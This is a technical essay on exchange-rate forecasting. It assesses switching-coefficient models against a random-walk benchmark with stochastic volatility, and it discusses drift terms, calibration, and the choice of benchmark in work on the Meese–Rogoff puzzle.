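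Suppose $b_t$ is 0.1, the intercept is switched off and the interest gap is two percentage points. The model then forecasts a change of 0.2%. If the interest gap is also switched off, the forecast is zero and the model becomes RW-SV.

Fan and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data with known coefficients. The estimated probability that a coefficient was switched on nearly matched the truth. Without the switch, estimates of coefficients that were really zero stayed near zero but were much less certain, which widens the forecast distribution.

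They then applied it to seven models of the pound–dollar rate. The interest parity model uses the difference in interest rates. The purchasing power parity model uses the distance between the exchange rate and relative prices, and the monetary model uses the distance between the exchange rate and relative money and output. The Taylor rule model uses the previous month's difference in interest rates, plus 1.5 times the difference in inflation and 0.5 times the difference in output gaps. The other three models use the latest monthly change in the price of oil, gold and copper respectively.

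### Seven models over 200 months

The table gives the results of the switching models against RW-SV for November 2000 to June 2017.

| Model | LPDR: 1 month | 3 | 6 | 12 | RMSFE ratio: 1 month | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest parity | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| Taylor rule | 2.5 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.984 | 0.969 |
| Purchasing power parity | 3.8 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
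| Monetary | 2.7 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.982 | 0.985 |
| Oil | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Gold | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.1 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Copper | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.986 | 0.990 |

The economic model does better in every entry. Its CRPS is also lower in all 28 cases, by 1.1% to 1.8% at one month, 0.4% to 2.1% at three, 1.6% to 2.0% at six and 1.2% to 2.7% at twelve. The LPDR is above 3, which Fan and colleagues treat as strong support, in 22 of the 28 cases.

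The margins are small. An LPDR of 3.8 over 200 months means that, on average, the model gave the outcome about 2% more probability density than RW-SV did. The Taylor rule's result at twelve months is for the change in a single month, not the total change over the year.

Most of the improvement over other versions of the same models comes from the switch that lets coefficients be exactly zero. Fan and colleagues also tested a version without it, in which coefficients could still move or stay constant. That version scored 4.5 to 14.1 points below RW-SV on the log score, for every model at all four horizons. For interest parity at one month, adding the switch raised the LPDR from −9.4 to +3.5 and lowered the RMSFE ratio from 1.078 to 0.984, with the same interest rates as input. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from making fewer bad forecasts.

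The similarity of the seven results also makes it hard to attribute the gains to the economics behind the predictors. Gold did about as well as interest parity at six and twelve months, and no predictor was consistently the best. All seven models share an intercept that can switch on and off, which could have improved all their forecasts. Fan and colleagues do not include a model with only this intercept. If such a model also had an LPDR of about 3, the predictors would have added nothing.

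Some of the one-month forecasts also use data on prices, money or output for the month that has just ended, which statistics offices publish weeks later. This gives the purchasing power parity, monetary and Taylor rule models a small advantage over a forecaster working in real time. It doesn't affect the models based on interest rates or commodity prices.

### Equal errors, very different log scores

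Fan and colleagues compared the switching models with linear models that have constant coefficients, estimated on an expanding window, on the last 100 months and on the last 50. The table gives one-month-ahead results for every version of the interest parity model. The CRPS column gives the difference from RW-SV in units of the data's standard deviation. The last column counts outcomes in the lowest and highest tenths of the forecast distribution, where about 40 of the 200 should fall.

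| Version | LPDR | CRPS difference | RMSFE ratio | Outcomes in the outer tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, expanding window | −29.7 | +0.0063 | 1.0166 | 30 |
| Linear, last 100 months | −5.9 | +0.0067 | 1.0167 | 28 |
| Linear, last 50 months | −5.8 | +0.0071 | 1.0163 | 30 |
| Moving coefficients, no switch | −9.4 | +0.0396 | 1.0778 | 34 |
| Moving coefficients with switch | +3.5 | −0.0095 | 0.9841 | 37 |
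| RW-SV | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

The expanding-window model's log score is 24 points lower than the 100-month model's, although their errors are equally large. For normal forecasts with a well-chosen constant spread, an RMSFE ratio of 1.0166 lowers the log score by about $200 \times \ln 1.0166 = 3.3$ points over 200 months. The other 26 points of the expanding-window model's shortfall against RW-SV must come from the shape or width of its distributions. Most of this model's negative LPDR therefore has nothing to do with whether interest rates predict the pound, although Fan and colleagues treat the linear models' negative LPDRs as confirmation of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle.

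The expanding-window model's loss of 24 points over 200 months does not seem to come from adapting too slowly and so having the wrong variance all the time. A loss that large would require a standard deviation about 27% too small or 48% too large throughout, and either error would raise the average CRPS by at least 0.011. The model's CRPS is slightly better than the 100-month model's, and its tails contain about as many outcomes.

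The loss therefore probably comes mostly from a few months with very large changes. An outcome six standard deviations from the forecast scores 18 points less than one at its centre. If the standard deviation were 50% larger, the same outcome would be four standard deviations away, and the model would score about 10 points better in that month. The effect on the average CRPS would be tiny. Fan and colleagues specify that the linear models have constant coefficients but not how their variance behaves, so it isn't clear why the window matters so much.

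The linear results are also oddly similar across the three windows. Within each of the seven models and four horizons, the RMSFE ratios differ by at most 0.0006. Estimating two coefficients from 50 months instead of 100 should raise the mean squared error by about 2%, and the RMSFE ratio by about 0.01. Strong priors could explain the similarity, because they would pull the estimates from every window toward the same values. Until someone explains it, the linear results are weak evidence of how much a shorter window helps.

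### How strong is the evidence against RW-SV?

The switching models' log scores and squared errors largely measure the same success. By the same calculation, their smaller errors would produce an average LPDR of 2.3 at one month and 3.6 at twelve, and the actual averages are 2.9 and 3.8. This suggests that the models didn't win merely by having a better variance, but it also means that the LPDRs add little independent support to the point forecasts. The case for the models depends mainly on whether a 1% to 3% reduction in error could be luck.

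Pairwise Diebold–Mariano tests mostly could not rule that out, as Fan and colleagues report that few were significant. One would expect this even if the models were truly better. If a model explained 3.2% of the variance of monthly changes, which corresponds to the interest parity ratio of 0.984, the test statistic would average about 1.3 after 200 months, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The average would take nearly 500 months, or about 40 years, to reach that threshold.

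To get a clearer answer, they pooled the 84 Diebold–Mariano statistics from seven models and twelve horizons, and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether these tend to have the same sign. The p-value was 0.0000. But the test assumes that the 84 statistics are independent, and they are closely related. The statistics are based on almost the same months, the same benchmark and models with a common intercept, and forecasts made eleven and twelve months ahead differ by only one month of information. Copying a single, weakly favourable statistic 84 times would also give a p-value of practically zero. The pooled result therefore doesn't establish that the economic models are better.

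Another of their tests, the model confidence set, accounts for the number of models compared. It starts with all the models and removes the worst until the rest are statistically indistinguishable. At one month, the seven switching models ranked in the top seven on squared error, log score and CRPS. RW-SV ranked fourteenth, eighth and fourteenth, but it stayed in the 95% set on all three measures, so the test did not find it significantly worse than the top models. On squared error, the test removed only 3 of 37 models, which suggests that 200 months are too few to distinguish them.

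Fan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that RW-SV is "systematically inferior". A more cautious reading is that the switching models look slightly better for the pound in this period. Fan and colleagues report similar results for the Canadian dollar and the yen, but all three exchange rates are against the US dollar, so the results aren't fully independent. Although the paper dates from September 2025, its data end in June 2017. Testing the same models on later data would be much more informative than further tests on the original 200 months.

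### A benchmark with room for improvement

RW-SV's intervals were too wide in this contest. Its outer 2.5% tails contained only 4 outcomes instead of the expected 10, compared with an average of about 7 for the switching models. The switching models' better coverage makes them more useful for judging risk, but the benchmark they beat had a fault that is easy to correct.

Recalibration is one way to correct a density forecast. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) applies it to nine currencies against the dollar. For each past forecast, Wu and Griffin calculate the probability it gave to values at or below the actual outcome. These probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one if the forecasts are right, and bunch in the middle if the forecasts are too wide. Recalibration raises the density where more outcomes fell than forecast and lowers it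 where fewer did. Wu and Griffin show that the largest possible gain in the average log score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual distribution of these probabilities and an even one.

The coverage figures that Fan and colleagues published are enough for a rough version of this exercise.

| Part of RW-SV's one-month forecast distribution | Expected outcomes | Actual outcomes | Factor applied to the density |
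|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 2.5% | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Next 7.5% | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Middle 80% | 160 | 184 | 1.15 |
| Next 7.5% | 15 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Highest 2.5% | 5 | 3 | 0.60 |

The gain in log score is the sum, over all parts, of the number of outcomes in each part times the log of its factor, which is $184\ln 1.15 + 12\ln 0.4 + \ln 0.2 + 3\ln 0.6$, or 11.6 points. This is about three times the largest LPDR of any economic model at one month. The same treatment would improve the switching interest parity model by only 2.3 points, so RW-SV would move from 3.5 points behind it to almost 6 points ahead.

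This calculation uses hindsight. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would appear to gain about 2 points from such an adjustment, and a real forecaster would have to estimate the factors from earlier months. But the remaining gain is large compared with the LPDRs in the contest. Wu and Griffin, who estimate their adjustments from past data, raised the log score of a badly calibrated forecast by up to 0.05 points a month, which would be 10 points over 200 months.

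It isn't clear why RW-SV's intervals were so wide. The switching models have the same volatility equation and the same data, so stochastic volatility is unlikely to be the cause, but the priors might be. Whatever the cause, a researcher who wants a demanding benchmark should check its coverage before the contest and correct it if necessary.

### Combining the models

No one knows in advance which economic model will do best, so forecasters often combine several. Fan and colleagues combined the seven linear models by treating their forecasts as predictors:

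$$y_t = w_{t,0} + \sum_{j=1}^{7} w_{t,j}\,\hat y_{t,j} + e_t .$$

The weights $w_{t,j}$ can drop to zero, stay constant or change over time, like the coefficients in the single models. They can also be negative, so a model that is usually wrong in the same direction can still be useful. The intercept corrects for errors that the models share. Learning the weights uses some of the data, which left 100 months for the test, from March 2009 to June 2017.

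RW-SV had a better log score than this combination at all twelve horizons, by 1.8 to 5.0 points, as well as a lower CRPS at eleven horizons and a lower RMSFE at nine. Fan and colleagues write that the combination beats the random walk on RMSFE beyond nine months, but in their figures it is ahead at ten and eleven months and slightly behind at twelve. Its advantage at ten months is partly due to an unexplained jump in the benchmark's RMSFE, which rises from 0.990 at nine months to 1.008 at ten, then falls to 0.992 at eleven. The benchmark's no-change forecast is the same at every horizon, so its error should hardly vary.

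The combination did beat dynamic Bayesian predictive synthesis, a widely used alternative that also gives models changing weights but never excludes any of them. That method trailed RW-SV by 2 to 23 points. Wu and Griffin's results may explain why. When they applied Bayesian predictive synthesis to nine currencies, its 90% intervals contained up to 96% of outcomes. For the pound, the intervals narrowed slowly over the years and barely changed during the turmoil of 2008 and 2009.

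Their other combination adapted much better. It mixes the distributions from 32 models based on interest parity and gives more weight to those with good recent log scores. It also uses past performance to set how quickly old scores lose influence. Its interval for the pound widened sharply in the crisis and then contracted. A standard test found no significant miscalibration for any of the nine currencies, and recalibration did not significantly improve the combination's log score for any of them. Wu and Griffin compare these combinations with each other and with their recalibrated versions, so their results don't show whether the adaptive one would beat RW-SV.

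Fan and colleagues built their combined forecast from linear models, so it does not refute their single-model results. They leave combining the switching models to future research. They do not report how the single switching models did in these last 100 months, so most of the earlier gains may have come before March 2009.

### Earlier wins against weaker benchmarks

Earlier studies found density forecasts easier to improve than point forecasts, but their benchmarks made different assumptions about volatility. Abbate and Marcellino's random walk, whose 68% intervals contained every one-month outcome, is the clearest example of a benchmark that was too easy to beat.

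For that to happen over about 350 months, the standard deviation must have been at least as large as the biggest monthly change in the test, which included the financial crisis. If a currency normally moves by 3% a month and its largest move is 15%, the standard deviation is at least five times too large. That lowers the benchmark's log score by 1.13 points a month, or about 400 over the test. A model with only a sensible constant variance could beat such a benchmark by a huge margin.

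At two years, the random walk's 68% intervals contained between 65% of outcomes, for the Canadian dollar, and 95%, for the yen. A random walk's intervals should widen with the square root of the horizon, which would have kept coverage roughly constant. The decline in coverage at longer horizons suggests that the intervals were about equally wide at every horizon, as if the standard deviation described the level of the exchange rate instead of its changes.

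The differences among Abbate and Marcellino's own models are more informative. The closest to RW-SV forecasts each currency only from its own past and has changing volatility. It estimates the variance as a weighted average of squared errors, with each error's weight falling by 4% a month and so halving in 17 months. One month ahead, models that used all nine currencies together had better log scores than this one. Models with constant volatility did about as well as those with changing volatility. Information from other currencies might therefore improve even on RW-SV, although the single-currency model could also have lost because its variance formula was poor.

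Economic fundamentals helped less consistently. A model with fundamentals, constant coefficients and constant volatility had the best log scores at one and two years for a third of the currencies. This is more promising than the wins over the random walk, because it came against models with changing volatility. However, those models held volatility at its latest level for the whole two years. RW-SV lets volatility return toward its average, so it should be harder to beat at long horizons, especially for forecasts made in a crisis.

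Hauzenberger and Huber compared their models with a driftless random walk for eight currencies, starting in January 2005. Their models switch between regimes with different predictors, and in some versions each regime has its own variance. The table shows how much separate variances changed the one-month LPDR for models that used all the predictors in every regime and let interest rates affect the chance of a switch.

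| Currency | Regimes | One variance for all regimes | A variance for each regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar | 2 | −22.2 | +4.1 |
| Australian dollar | 4 | −23.9 | +8.3 |
| Canadian dollar | 2 | −42.8 | +33.1 |
| Canadian dollar | 4 | −50.3 | +34.8 |

Changing the variance turned clear losses into wins. The gains were largest when exchange rates were volatile, and several models did consistently worse than the benchmark in normal times. The benchmark probably had a constant variance. Hauzenberger and Huber's linear models stayed within about 4 points of it for both currencies, as one would expect if they and the benchmark had the same kind of variance.

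RW-SV would probably remove much of the Canadian models' advantage, since it also adapts when volatility changes, but it might not remove all of it. Some Canadian models used different economic predictors in each regime but the same variance in all of them. These models scored about 36 points above the random walk, and giving each regime its own variance made them worse. For the yen, there is hardly any need to test against RW-SV, because no model beat even the simpler random walk one month ahead.

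In *Can the Random Walk Model be Beaten in Out-Of-Sample Density Forecasts?* (2007), Hong, Li and Zhao set a higher standard by including a random walk with GARCH volatility and fat-tailed shocks in their intraday forecasts of the euro and the yen. Some non-linear models, such as those that switch between regimes, still produced better density forecasts. Of the earlier wins, this one is the most likely to hold against RW-SV, because the benchmark already had changing volatility. But the models won by describing how the shape of the distribution changes, so the result is not evidence that interest rates or prices predict exchange rates. It also may not carry over to monthly data, because volatility changes much more within a day than from month to month.

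RW-SV has not become the standard benchmark since then. Three studies from 2026 use the plain no-change forecast: *Economic Fundamentals and Short-Run Exchange Rate Prediction*, *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* and *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*. The choice between the two benchmarks makes no difference for point forecasts. The last of these studies also reports probabilistic forecasts, but compares its models with the random walk on the level of the exchange rate.

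### What better forecasts are worth to an investor

Some researchers judge forecasts by how much an investor could gain from them. They simulate a portfolio based on each model and calculate the performance fee, which is the most an investor would pay to switch from the random-walk portfolio to another model's. The investor dislikes risk, so the fee depends on the volatility of returns as well as their average.

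The random-walk investor still trades. If the exchange rate is not expected to change, the expected gain from holding a foreign currency is the difference in interest rates. A standard rule sets the share of wealth to invest at

$$\frac{\text{expected excess return}}{\gamma\,\sigma^2} ,$$

where $\gamma$ measures the investor's dislike of risk and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return. With an interest gap of 2%, $\gamma = 5$ and a standard deviation of 10%, the investor puts 40% of their wealth into the currency. If the standard deviation doubles to 20%, the share falls to 10%.

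An investor who assumes constant volatility would keep the 40% position through a crisis, while one who uses RW-SV would reduce it. The second investor could therefore do better with the same no-change forecast. A performance fee measures the value of an economic predictor only if both portfolios are based on the same volatility model.

*An Economic Evaluation of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (Della Corte, Sarno and Tsiakas, 2009), the best-known test of this kind, found that models based on interest parity and purchasing power parity outperformed the random walk by both statistical and economic criteria. According to Abbate and Marcellino, it also established that changing volatility is important to how well fundamentals forecast one month ahead. The volatility assumed for the random-walk portfolio is therefore crucial, because the fee an investor would pay to adopt fundamentals and stochastic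 volatility together reflects the value of both.

Abbate and Marcellino ran their own test for a US investor who trades once a month. Portfolios based on models with changing coefficients and volatility earned higher average returns than a static random-walk strategy, but also more volatile ones. The investor would pay the highest fee for a model that added economic fundamentals, though they describe the amount as not economically large. Because the random-walk strategy was static, this fee may partly reflect better risk management. It would probably be smaller if the comparison were with a strategy based on RW-SV.

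## What a drift term does at short and long horizons

Differences in interest rates and inflation, and the reward for holding risky assets, are reasons to expect a price to drift. But the forecaster has to estimate the drift from past prices, so including it can make forecasts less accurate when the true drift is small.

### When an estimated drift pays

Let $m$ be the true drift per month, $s$ the standard deviation of the monthly shocks, and $T$ the number of past monthly changes available. The shocks are independent and, for now, equally volatile.

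The driftless forecast of the total change over $h$ months is zero. Its error consists of the accumulated drift, $hm$, and the sum of $h$ shocks, which has a variance of $hs^2$. The mean squared error is therefore

$$h s^2 + h^2 m^2 .$$

A forecaster who estimates the drift takes the average of the $T$ past changes. This average has a variance of $s^2/T$ around the true drift, and the forecast multiplies it by $h$, so the mean squared error is

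$$h s^2 + h^2\,\frac{s^2}{T} .$$

The shocks contribute $hs^2$ to both expressions, and $h^2$ cancels when comparing the remaining terms. The estimated drift gives smaller errors on average only if $m^2$ exceeds $s^2/T$, which means

$$T > \left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^2 .$$

The horizon does not appear in this condition. If a forecaster has too little data for the drift to help one month ahead, it won't help five years ahead either. The horizon affects only the size of the gain or loss. The RMSFE ratio of the model with drift to the driftless one is

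$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + h/T}{1 + h\,m^2/s^2}} ,$$

which moves further from one as $h$ grows.

For a currency with a monthly standard deviation of 2.5% and a drift of 0.05% a month (0.6% a year), including an estimated drift improves the forecast on average only with more than $(2.5/0.05)^2 = 2{,}500$ months of data, or 208 years. A share index with a standard deviation of 4.5% and a drift of 0.6% a month needs only about 56 months. The table shows the expected errors in the total log change, in per cent, for a forecaster with 20 years of data.

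| Series | Months ahead | RMSFE without drift | RMSFE with estimated drift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 1 | 2.50 | 2.51 | 1.002 |
| Currency | 12 | 8.68 | 8.87 | 1.022 |
| Currency | 60 | 19.6 | 21.7 | 1.105 |
| Share index | 1 | 4.54 | 4.51 | 0.993 |
| Share index | 12 | 17.2 | 16.0 | 0.930 |
| Share index | 60 | 50.1 | 39.0 | 0.778 |

Including an estimated drift hardly changes the accuracy of either forecast one month ahead. At five years, it makes the currency forecast 10% worse and the share forecast 22% better.

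When the target is the change in a single month, the drift enters the forecast only once, however far away the month is, so none of this growth occurs. At every horizon, the mean squared error is $s^2 + m^2$ without the drift and $s^2 + s^2/T$ with an estimated drift, so the ratio stays at 1.002 for the currency and 0.993 for the share index.

Leaving out a large drift also puts the forecast distribution in the wrong place. Even with the right volatility, the driftless model's 95% interval for the share index at five years runs from −68% to +68%. The average outcome is +36%, so the interval contains only about 82% of outcomes, and nearly all the others fall above it. For the currency, the interval still contains almost 95% of outcomes.

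More frequent data don't improve the estimate of a constant drift in this simple setting. The average monthly change is the last log price minus the first, divided by the number of months, so the prices in between cancel out. Twenty years of daily prices give the same estimate as twenty years of monthly ones.

A drift term can improve forecasts even when the drift is not statistically significant. At the break-even point, the true drift is exactly one standard error from zero. Reaching the usual 5% threshold of 1.96 standard errors takes about 3.8 times as much data, or 18 years for the share index and 800 years for the currency.

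There is also a middle course, which is to use only a fraction of the estimated drift. The fraction that minimizes the expected squared error is

$$\frac{T}{T + (s/m)^2} .$$

With 20 years of data, the right fraction is 9% for the currency and 81% for the share index. The forecaster has to guess it because $m$ is unknown, but a Bayesian prior centred on zero has a similar effect. The driftless model corresponds to a prior so strong that the data cannot change it.

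### Calm months count for more

When volatility changes, the simple average is no longer the best estimate of the drift. A 1% rise in a calm month is better evidence of an upward drift than a 1% rise in a month when prices are swinging by 5%. If the forecaster knew each month's variance, $\sigma_t^2$, the most accurate estimate would be

$$\hat m = \frac{\sum y_t/\sigma_t^2}{\sum 1/\sigma_t^2} .$$

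RW-drift-SV applies weights of this kind, using estimated variances and averaging over their uncertainty.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1.5% in half the currency's months and 3.2% in the other half, which leaves the overall figure at 2.5%. Each calm month gets about 4.6 times the weight of a turbulent one. The weighted drift estimate is as accurate as a simple average of 69% more data, so the break-even point falls from 2,500 months to about 1,480. That is about 123 years, still far more data than any floating currency offers.

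The weighting assumes that the drift is the same in calm and turbulent months. Suppose a share index rises by an average of 1.2% in calm months and 0% in turbulent ones, and the two are equally common. Its true drift is 0.6% a month, but the same weights would give an estimate of about 1.0%. A five-year forecast would then be 23 percentage points too high.

Currencies that rise slowly and occasionally crash present the same danger. The currency in the earlier example, which rises by 0.5% in most months and falls by 9.5% in a few, has zero drift. A model with stochastic volatility would tend to assign high volatility to the crash months and give them less weight, so it would estimate an upward drift that doesn't exist.

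### The pound with and without drift

Fan and colleagues ran both RW-drift-SV and RW-SV in their 200-month test on the pound, which isolates the effect of the drift. The table gives CRPS differences in units of the data's standard deviation.

| Months ahead | RMSFE ratio | CRPS difference | LPDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0017 | +0.0015 | −0.39 |
| 3 | 1.0049 | +0.0023 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 1.0002 | −0.0003 | −0.29 |
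| 12 | 0.9961 | −0.0024 | −0.51 |

The drift made almost no difference. It changed the RMSFE and the CRPS by at most about half of one per cent, and all the LPDRs were far from the threshold of 3.

These results are close to what an unnecessary drift should produce. When the true drift is zero, estimating one from $T$ months of data lowers the log score by about $1/(2T)$ points per month. The estimation sample grew from 130 to 329 months during the test, so the total loss should be about 0.47 points, and the RMSFE ratio should be about 1.002. Chance could easily move the ratio by 0.005 in either direction over 200 months, so the test can't distinguish a useless drift from a slightly useful one.

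The effect of drift should not grow with the horizon, since the target is a single month's change, and the LPDRs show no clear trend. The RMSFE ratio falls between three and twelve months, but probably not because drift becomes useful further ahead. The benchmark's total log score is nearly the same at every horizon, which suggests that all four rows cover the same 200 months. For any given month, the forecasts made twelve months and one month earlier differ only because the later one estimates drift from eleven more months of data.

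At twelve months, the model with drift has the better RMSFE and CRPS, but the driftless model has the better log score. An RMSFE reduction of 0.4% would normally add about 0.8 points to the LPDR, but the LPDR is −0.51. Simulation noise may explain part of the conflict. The point forecasts are averages of 4,000 draws, and their noise can move the RMSFE ratio by about 0.002, which matters when the models differ by so little. The log score avoids this noise because it averages exact normal densities, so it is probably the more reliable measure here.

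The drift did not correct RW-SV's distributions either, which were too wide. Equally few outcomes fell in the top and bottom tenths of the one-month forecast distribution with and without drift, but adding it changed the split between the upper and lower tails from 9–7 to 11–5.

The model confidence set included both RW-drift-SV and RW-SV on all three measures. At one month, RW-drift-SV ranked four places below RW-SV on squared error and one place below it on the log score and the CRPS. At two months, it ranked one place lower on the log score but one place higher on the other two. The main paper gives no separate drift results for the Canadian dollar or the yen.

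### A drift hidden in the data

The test also has a flaw in its data preparation. Fan and colleagues say they standardized all variables to a mean of zero and a variance of one. The benchmark's RMSFE of about 0.95 shows that the exchange-rate changes were among them, since an error in percentage points would be larger and one in log units much smaller. They do not say which months they used to calculate the mean.

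If the changes were standardized using the whole sample, the driftless model, RW-SV, would contain a drift based partly on months after the forecast date. Let $\bar y$ be the average monthly change from 1990 to 2017 and $d$ the standard deviation. The standardized change is $(y_t - \bar y)/d$, so a forecast of zero on this scale is a forecast of $\bar y$ on the original one. RW-drift-SV would then estimate a correction to that drift, and a prior centred on zero would pull the model's total drift toward $\bar y$.

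Rossi warns about this kind of error in her survey. Removing a full-sample average or trend uses future data and can give a model an unfair advantage over the random walk. In this case, the benchmark would also benefit.

Even for a currency with no true drift, using its average monthly change over all 330 months as the drift would add about 0.3 points to the log score over a 200-month test, which is as large as the differences between RW-SV and RW-drift-SV. The effect was probably smaller for the pound, which fell from about 1.61 dollars at the end of 1989 to about 1.30 in June 2017, an average change of roughly −0.065% a month. With a monthly standard deviation of 2.5%, including that drift would reduce the RMSFE by about 0.03% and add less than 0.1 points to the log score.

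Standardizing the predictors could matter more. In an ordinary regression, subtracting a constant from a predictor does not change the forecast, because the intercept adjusts. But in the switching models the intercept can be set to zero, and the forecast then depends on how far the predictor is from its average. If that average includes future months, the forecast uses information that a forecaster at the time lacked.

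The purchasing power parity model is the most exposed to look-ahead bias, because subtracting the full-sample average from its predictor would add information about the level the exchange rate would later fluctuate around, relative to prices. Engel and Wu's simulations illustrate that even a random walk seems to return to its average when the average comes from the whole sample. The purchasing power parity model had the highest LPDR at one and three months, and part of that success could come from the standardization. Repeating the test with means and variances calculated only from past data would show whether it does.

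### Drifts that failed when the trend changed

Engel (1994), in *Can the Markov switching model forecast exchange rates?*, provides evidence from 13 exchange rates on how drift affects forecasts of total changes. The contest on the pound can't show this. Engel estimated each drift on quarterly data from 1973 to early 1986 and forecast the total change over one, two and four quarters during the following five years. The table converts his results for six rates against the dollar to RMSFE ratios. Values above one favour the driftless model.

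| Currency | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 4 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| French franc | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| Italian lira | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| Pound | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.22 |
| German mark | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Yen | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Swiss franc | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

As the formula predicts, the ratios move further from one as the horizon lengthens. The driftless model had smaller errors for the same nine of the 13 exchange rates at every horizon, and the model with drift had smaller errors for the other four.

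The losses are too large to come from estimation error alone. With 51 quarters of data, a useless drift should raise the RMSFE by about 1% at one quarter and 4% at four quarters, but the lira's drift raised the four-quarter RMSFE by 49%. The lira had fallen against the dollar over the estimation period, and Engel's tests indicate that its average change was different afterwards. The derivation assumes a constant drift, so it understates the risk of projecting an old trend forward.

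Drift terms tended to make forecasts worse when past data supported them more strongly. The estimated drift was significant at the 5% level for four exchange rates, and the driftless model forecast all four more accurately. In the four cases where including a drift helped, the estimate was less than one standard error from zero. But these results cover only one five-year period, and the exchange rates share currencies, with three of the four significant drifts involving the yen and two involving the lira. The difference in squared errors between the two models was significant at the 5% level only for the dollar–lira rate.

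These results complicate an argument that Engel takes from his earlier work with James Hamilton. Engel and Hamilton hold that the random walk with drift is the appropriate benchmark if the drift is significant in the estimation sample, and that choosing the driftless version after seeing it do better would be cheating. They are right that the forecaster must choose before the test, but significance turned out to be a poor guide to which model would forecast better. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting results against both benchmarks.

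### Choosing the benchmark

Rossi reports that, in the literature, a drift term usually makes exchange-rate forecasts worse. Her own tests use only the driftless random walk. She attributes conflicting results on non-linear models to the choice of benchmark. Meese and Rose used a random walk with drift, while Chinn, and later Chinn and Meese, used one without.

The size of the effect makes her explanation plausible, particularly at long horizons. With 48 past observations, the window Rossi lists for Chinn, estimating an unnecessary drift raises the RMSFE by about 1% one period ahead and 12% twelve periods ahead. A model with an RMSFE 5% below that of the benchmark with drift would therefore forecast less accurately than the driftless benchmark twelve periods ahead. The studies also differed in other ways, so the benchmark may not account for the whole disagreement.

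A random walk with drift can help isolate what a predictor adds, even when it is the weaker benchmark. Most economic models include an intercept, which acts as a drift. If shares rise steadily, such a model can beat the driftless random walk even when its predictors are worthless. Using a random walk with drift as the benchmark removes that advantage, because it also estimates an average change.

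Ahmed, Liu and Valente (2014), in *Can Currency-Based Risk Factors Help Forecast Exchange Rates?*, used the random walk with drift as their benchmark. They tested models based on three sources of currency risk: the return on a broad basket of currencies against the dollar, the return on the carry trade, and changes in global currency volatility. They found that the models largely failed to beat the benchmark with either eight-year or expanding estimation windows, and that investors gained nothing by switching to them. Since the driftless model is usually harder to beat, failing against the version with drift is more informative than beating it would have been.

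Whether the benchmark includes a drift term also affects significance tests that rely on simulated random walks. According to Rossi, Kilian argued in 1999 that if the benchmark is driftless, the simulated data must be driftless too. Otherwise, a competing model with an intercept can fit the simulated drift and forecast better than the benchmark for reasons unrelated to its predictors, which distorts the threshold for significance.

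### Direction and profit

Moosa and Burns (2016), in *The random walk as a forecasting benchmark*, dispute the claim that the driftless model always forecasts better. They argue that no theory requires it to, which agrees with the break-even condition. In their results, the driftless model can have the lower root mean squared error, but the model with drift predicts direction better, scores better on measures that combine direction with size, and is more profitable. It does better still when the drift can change over time. They had argued in *A reappraisal of the Meese–Rogoff puzzle* (2014) that relying on the root mean squared error explains why economic models seem unable to beat the random walk.

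A drift can improve the direction of a forecast while making its squared error worse. Suppose the true drift is 0.05% a month and the estimate is 0.30%. The estimate has the right sign, so it predicts the direction correctly slightly more than half the time. But it misses the true drift by 0.25 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for a forecast of no change.

The driftless model never predicts a direction, so Engel leaves it out of his comparison of directional forecasts and suggests a coin toss as the equivalent. A small constant drift improves little on a coin toss in the currency example, where a forecaster who knew the true drift would be right in 50.8% of months. With 20 years of data, the estimated drift has the wrong sign 38% of the time, which reduces the success rate to about 50.2%. For the share index, a known drift gives the right direction in 55% of months and 85% of five-year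 periods.

Engel's constant-drift forecasts got the direction right about half the time, in 132 of 260 cases one quarter ahead, 126 of 247 at two quarters and 110 of 221 at four.

Profit is a more meaningful test for traders, but the result depends on what the driftless forecaster does. If a forecaster who expects no change doesn't trade, a strategy with drift may be more profitable simply because it earns the gap between interest rates or takes more risk. The results of Moosa and Burns are a good reason to report more than squared errors, but they don't show that the driftless model is a bad benchmark for point forecasts.

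### Drifts that change over time

A changing drift could explain why a constant one forecasts badly. Moosa (2004), in *What Is Wrong with Market-Based Forecasting of Exchange Rates?*, found a significant time-varying drift in six currency combinations and therefore rejected the simple random walk. To use such a drift, though, a forecaster has to recognize its current value before it changes again.

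Suppose the drift follows its own random walk, with monthly steps that have a standard deviation of $q$. Old data then become less relevant, so a longer sample doesn't make the estimate arbitrarily precise. When $q$ is small relative to $s$, even the best estimate of the drift has an error variance of about $sq$. With $s = 2.5\%$ and $q = 0.05\%$, the typical error is about 0.35 percentage points a month, or about 4 points a year. Tracking the drift reduces the squared forecast error only if the drift is usually larger than that.

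Engel allows larger and more abrupt changes. In his Markov switching model, the exchange rate is in one of two states, each with its own drift and variance. It stays in the same state the next quarter with a fixed probability. The forecaster doesn't observe the state and infers it from past changes in the rate.

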